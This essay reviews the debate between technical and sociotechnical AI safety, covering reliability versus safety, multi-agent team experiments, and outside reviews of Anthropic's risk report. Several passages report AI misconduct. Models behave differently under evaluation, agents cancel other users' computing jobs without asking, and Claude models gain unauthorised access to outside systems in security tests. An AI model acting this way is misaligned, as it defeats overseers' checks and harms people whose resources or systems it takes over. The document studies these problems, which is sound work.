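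The Report's chapters on managing these risks concentrate on technical methods and describe their limits. The Report found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. It also described system safety engineering, which examines a whole operation, but *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) pointed out that the Report's summary left this passage out.

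The second edition appeared in February 2026. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes a larger role for societal resilience, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions respond to new threats. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary.

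*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, lists two of the critics, Alondra Nelson and Shalaleh Rismani, among its authors. Both have argued for a sociotechnical approach.

### Reliability and safety

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, bases his argument on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, which engineers can measure by testing the component. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it depends on how all the components, their users and their surroundings interact.

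Dobbe argues that technical methods can make a model more reliable, since they act on the model or the software around it. But in Dobbe's view, safety is a property of the whole system, so no result about the model alone can establish it.

An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs gave off a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and the software, as specified, treated the signal as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines too early. Dobbe's own example is accurate face recognition used to persecute a minority, although there the problem is the purpose rather than an unforeseen interaction.

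A system can also be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

A simple calculation shows how the two come apart. Suppose a hospital uses a program that suggests drug doses. The share of suggestions that lead to harm is

e × m + (1 − e) × d,

where e is the share that are wrong, m is the chance that a wrong suggestion gets past everyone and hurts a patient, and d is the chance that a correct one does. In one hospital the program is wrong 2% of the time, but a pharmacist catches 99% of the mistakes and correct suggestions do no harm. One suggestion in 5,000 leads to harm. A second hospital has a program that is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Nobody checks it, half its mistakes hurt someone, and in 0.2% of the other cases staff give a correct adult dose to a child.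 There, one suggestion in 400 leads to harm, although the program is 20 times as reliable.

Dobbe objects to the Report's definitions for this reason. The glossary describes a system as one or more models plus components such as filters and interfaces, which leaves out the pharmacist. It also defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Remedies such as staff training, work instructions or a ban on some uses are then overlooked, much as in the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

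He also criticises the Report for calling harm from malfunctions "unintended". Users may not have intended the harm, but developers who know that a model invents facts can foresee what will happen when people rely on it. He thinks responsibility should then lie with the developers, not with a layperson who failed to spot the error.

He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety requirements have to come from a particular setting and a general-purpose model is meant for every setting. Leveson's "curse of flexibility" makes this worse. Software developers don't face the physical limits that steel and concrete put on a bridge builder, so they can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or should not do.

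The distinction between reliability and safety is sound, and the calculation shows that it can matter a great deal, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Some facts about a model reduce danger in almost any setting. For example, a model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot teach any user to make one. System safety's own practice is to eliminate a hazard where possible rather than guard against it. Filtering dangerous biology out of pre-training data is an attempt to do that, though it does not prove that every system built on the model is safe.

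### Who decides what counts as safe

Other critics start from the definition of safety. In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, published an article in the journal *Science*. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on AI models. According to the article's opening paragraph, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises their position as a call to study the risks of AI within the wider social systems it belongs to.

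In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics cannot settle what "safe" means. They distinguish two reasons why a developer may not know. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the developer has not yet learned it, so a model could in principle learn it from data about people's preferences. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not agreed on a standard, so there is nothing to learn until they do.

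Dobbe and colleagues add an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if they matter about equally but are so different in kind that neither is better and no common scale measures both. Suppose a town wants a driverless bus. Slow walkers are safer if it waits longer at crossings, but more people can get to work and to the clinic on time if it waits less. An engineer can turn this into a formula by deciding how many minutes of delay equal one injury, but in choosing that number the engineer makes the town's decision for it. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create channels through which the people affected can object, and they treat dissent as evidence that the specification needs changing. They conclude that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not just a way of reaching it.

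That last step is hard to accept, because residents could deliberate for a year and still choose a bus with faulty brakes. They can decide together how to weigh delays against injuries, but someone still has to find out how many injuries each option causes and reject options that nobody would choose if they understood them.

Chen and Metcalf describe how a narrow definition got into the EU's AI Act. During negotiations, two committees of the European Parliament proposed requiring AI standards to take account of fundamental rights, the environment and society as a whole. The negotiators rejected the proposal, and the final text refers to technical standards.

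### The case for technical work

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given one of the clearest definitions of the technical problem. He considers an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants, which is often called intent alignment. An aligned assistant may still misunderstand a request or fail at it, and the person's wishes may be bad. Christiano narrowed the problem on purpose. Getting a machine to try to do what anyone wants is hard enough, and researchers can work on it without first agreeing on politics.

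Supporters of technical work can argue that this problem has to come first, because rules chosen by a parliament, a patients' council or a thousand voters, however good, have no effect if developers cannot get the model to follow them. The constitution that members of the American public wrote with Anthropic affected a model's answers only because a method already existed for training models to follow written principles.

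They can also point out that some failures are bad under every definition of harm. People who disagree about welfare fraud, pornography or free speech would all be worse off if AI systems deceived the people in charge of them or could no longer be shut down. The groups that sociotechnical researchers worry about most would be least able to protect themselves.

The most serious difficulty for Dobbe is that models might work against the people checking them. In the hospital calculation, m was fixed because a dosing program's mistakes don't depend on what the pharmacist will notice. If the first hospital's program made the same number of mistakes, but only of the kind the pharmacist misses, harm would rise from one suggestion in 5,000 to one in 50, with no change in the hospital's procedures. People who rely on checks therefore need to know whether the model will try to get round them, and only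 work on models can answer that. The question is a practical one because the 2026 Report found that some models behave differently under evaluation.

Sociotechnical methods have no ready answer to deliberate harm. At a 2023 workshop at Stanford University, Rismani presented a hazard analysis that Leveson had developed. When asked about such harm, Rismani said a security framework was usually more suitable (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

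### Whether questions of value can wait

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind divided alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into an AI so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which ones to build in. He thought people would never agree on a single moral theory, so he proposed looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

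Gabriel also warned that the two parts are connected, because the method limits which values a developer can build in. For example, training that maximises a total score suits a morality that adds up benefits much better than one that forbids certain acts whatever the benefit. By choosing the method, engineers may settle part of the question of values before anyone asks the public. Training on human ratings has this effect when it combines everyone's judgements into one score.

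Some alignment researchers agree. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns fellow researchers against looking for a technical subject that is certain to help humanity however others apply it, because no such subject exists. For example, a government that wanted to find and silence its critics would find an AI more useful if it had intent alignment, meaning that it faithfully tried to do what it was told.

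One argument for including more people comes from the mathematics of technical safety. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under mild assumptions, a machine that maximises a measure omitting something its user cares about eventually leaves the user worse off than at the start. This happens because the machine takes resources from whatever the measure omits. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the result to several people who each care about something different. If the designers forget one of them, the machine will eventually make that person worse off.

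Suppose a system controls two quantities, x and y, and resources limit it to

x + y ≤ 10.

One group cares about x and another about y, and each quantity starts at 5. If the designers measure only x, the system raises x to 10 and cuts y to 0. If y can fall below zero, as savings can turn into debt, the loss has no natural limit. When x reaches 100, for example, y is −90. The second group would have been better off with no system at all.

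Workshop participants questioned how well the proof applies to real systems, because it assumes that the quantities are independent. If both groups want a website free of viruses, a system built for one will also help the other. But where people compete for money, attention or appointments, the assumption is close enough to true that leaving someone out is dangerous.

So the technical problem comes first only in the sense that nobody can enforce a choice of values on a model without methods for shaping it. But people can decide whether to build a system, and whose interests its measure should include, without any advance in alignment. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council answered the first question before the city had tested its model.

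### Well-behaved agents in teams

If safety were a property of models, several copies of a safe model working together should also be safe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the same job either to a single agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself) or to a team of nine, in which one agent acted as project manager and split the work among eight programmer agents.

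In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and an untreated patient with sepsis would die. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. At $1,000 per patient, a program could treat at most 14 people and so catch at most half the cases. The result therefore depended on how the agents weighed lives against money.

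Tests of single agents would not have predicted how teams behaved. In one task, teams gave lives less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 and 1 for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

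Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. They had another model read the agents' logs and found that agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

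Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written statement of the safety goals brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable fix.

This is good evidence for Dobbe's main claim, because the models stayed the same and only the organisation changed. It also supports the other side, because a safety lead helps only if the model in that role gives weight to whether patients die, and because the study judged the teams against the behaviour of a single well-trained agent. The study covers one company's models and tasks built to force a conflict between two goals, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary work.

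### Agents that work for different people

The agents in that study shared one employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share a scarce resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios with models from several companies.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%. Larger teams had more agents that never did anything. About four to seven times per trial, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results. A developer who looked only at the overall result would therefore reward behaviour that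 the people whose jobs were cancelled would complain about.

In another setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine patient and rebooking them. Opus 5's coordinator managed both in 84% of cases and its team in 71%. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all of them in 57% of Opus 5's failures and still did not book a visit in time, so missing information was not the main reason for these failures. Firmer instructions, especially not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the team's success to 95%, well above the coordinator's.

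The fixes differed between settings, so a developer could not have found them by improving the model in general. Someone could write these instructions in an afternoon, but they had to know that in this clinic an urgent patient should displace a routine one. The researchers supplied that rule, which a real clinic would have to decide for itself.

An average can also hide who is worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two roads after giving them all the same forecast of what others would do. The agents made similar choices and crowded together, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Someone who had sent an agent would therefore have had a journey more than half an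 hour longer, on average, than someone who chose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents and reporting who ends up worse off.

### A company's risk report and its outside reviewers

Companies that build the most capable models publish arguments that the danger is under control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long section on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Its claims about the models include that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also claims that the company monitors what models do internally, confines them to restricted computing environments and reviews the code they write. Checking the report's conclusion would therefore require examining the company's practices as well as its models.

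METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

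The first finding supports technical researchers, because if a risk is low only while models are limited, managing it will require better methods as models improve. The finding about monitoring concerns the organisation, and no test of a model could have revealed it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic did redact a second study the following month. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate concern, but it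 means the public has to take much of the argument on trust.

Accidents can also involve failures by both the model and the organisation, so an inquiry that examines only the model can miss part of what went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. The same behaviour would have been harmless if the configuration had been correct, and a more cautious model might have noticed that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases because it overlooked a set of logs.

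### How far to stretch the word "safety"

Critics of technical safety want a wider definition of "safety", but its meaning has already broadened considerably. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, quotes a speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice president, that extended AI safety to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals and institutions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how talk of a cold war over AI also turned export controls on computer chips into a safety measure. Dobbe's reply to the Report begins with climate change, inequality and the influence of technology billionaires on elections.

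The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this kind of widening "concept creep". The practical objection to it is that an engineer can test whether a sepsis program misses patients, but not whether it is safe if "safe" also means low-carbon, democratic and good for national security. Such a broad definition also lets a company report progress on whichever part is easiest. And it hides conflicts, since a measure that makes a country more secure may make some of its residents less secure.

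The objection does not justify going back to a definition based on model outputs. A missed sepsis case is a safety failure whether a model or a rota caused it. Widening the list of causes that count, as Leveson does, is different from widening the list of values. Lourino Chemane, who leads Mozambique's work on a national AI strategy, described safety as protecting people as well as systems, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). That description is broader than the Report's 2025 definition but still narrow enough to check. Privacy, equality and democratic control have their own names and laws, and may be better protected under those than as branches of safety.

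### Attempts at common ground

The two camps differ partly because they developed separately. At the Stanford workshop, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described AI safety as a community with its own forums, vocabulary and source texts, and close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People who work on fairness and accountability mostly publish elsewhere. Workshop participants from both groups agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Many thought that training on human ratings comes too late in development, which is consistent with the experiments on pre-training data.

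In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their inputs. They argue that equating the field with the risk of human extinction puts off people who would otherwise support it. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, a group that includes several alignment researchers, likewise report that the camps want many of the same outcomes. They propose research on AI as part of larger social systems.

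Governments and companies have moved a little in the same direction. In May 2026, experts from AI companies, universities, public institutes and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They added societal resilience to an earlier list of three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. They also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. But these are priorities for technical research, and it is much harder to agree on who may stop a product because of a risk than to agree to study that risk.

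### Whether the critics' methods scale

A great advantage of technical methods is that a developer who finds a better way to train or test a model can apply it to every copy. Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, takes more labour for each system. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the operation, look for control actions that would be dangerous, and work out how each could happen. De Troya and colleagues used a method of this kind to study a Dutch city's welfare software.

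Participants in the discussion at Stanford identified two further limits. The analysis assumes that someone controls the system and that the analysts already know which losses they care about. Both assumptions are reasonable for a hospital but doubtful for a chatbot, which accepts almost any question and can give almost any answer. Tegan Maharaj, another speaker, proposed simulating whole populations to find risks that nobody has listed, using contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. That approach still needs experts in each field to make the simulation realistic.

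Where lives are at stake, Dobbe recommends avoiding the problem by using simpler, single-purpose models that engineers can analyse, instead of general-purpose AI. Hospitals, airlines and courts can follow that advice because they decide what to install. It offers little to a person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain. No institution stands between that person and the model, so their protection comes mostly from the developer's training and testing.

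The experiments with teams of agents suggest an easier way to apply system safety. Srinivasan and colleagues turned an old lesson about organisations, that somebody must be responsible for the whole, into a few lines of instructions that anyone can reuse. The instructions worked because the task stated which loss mattered. A company that deploys a team of agents in a clinic or a benefits office would have to write that statement itself, and would need to ask patients or claimants what they stand to lose.
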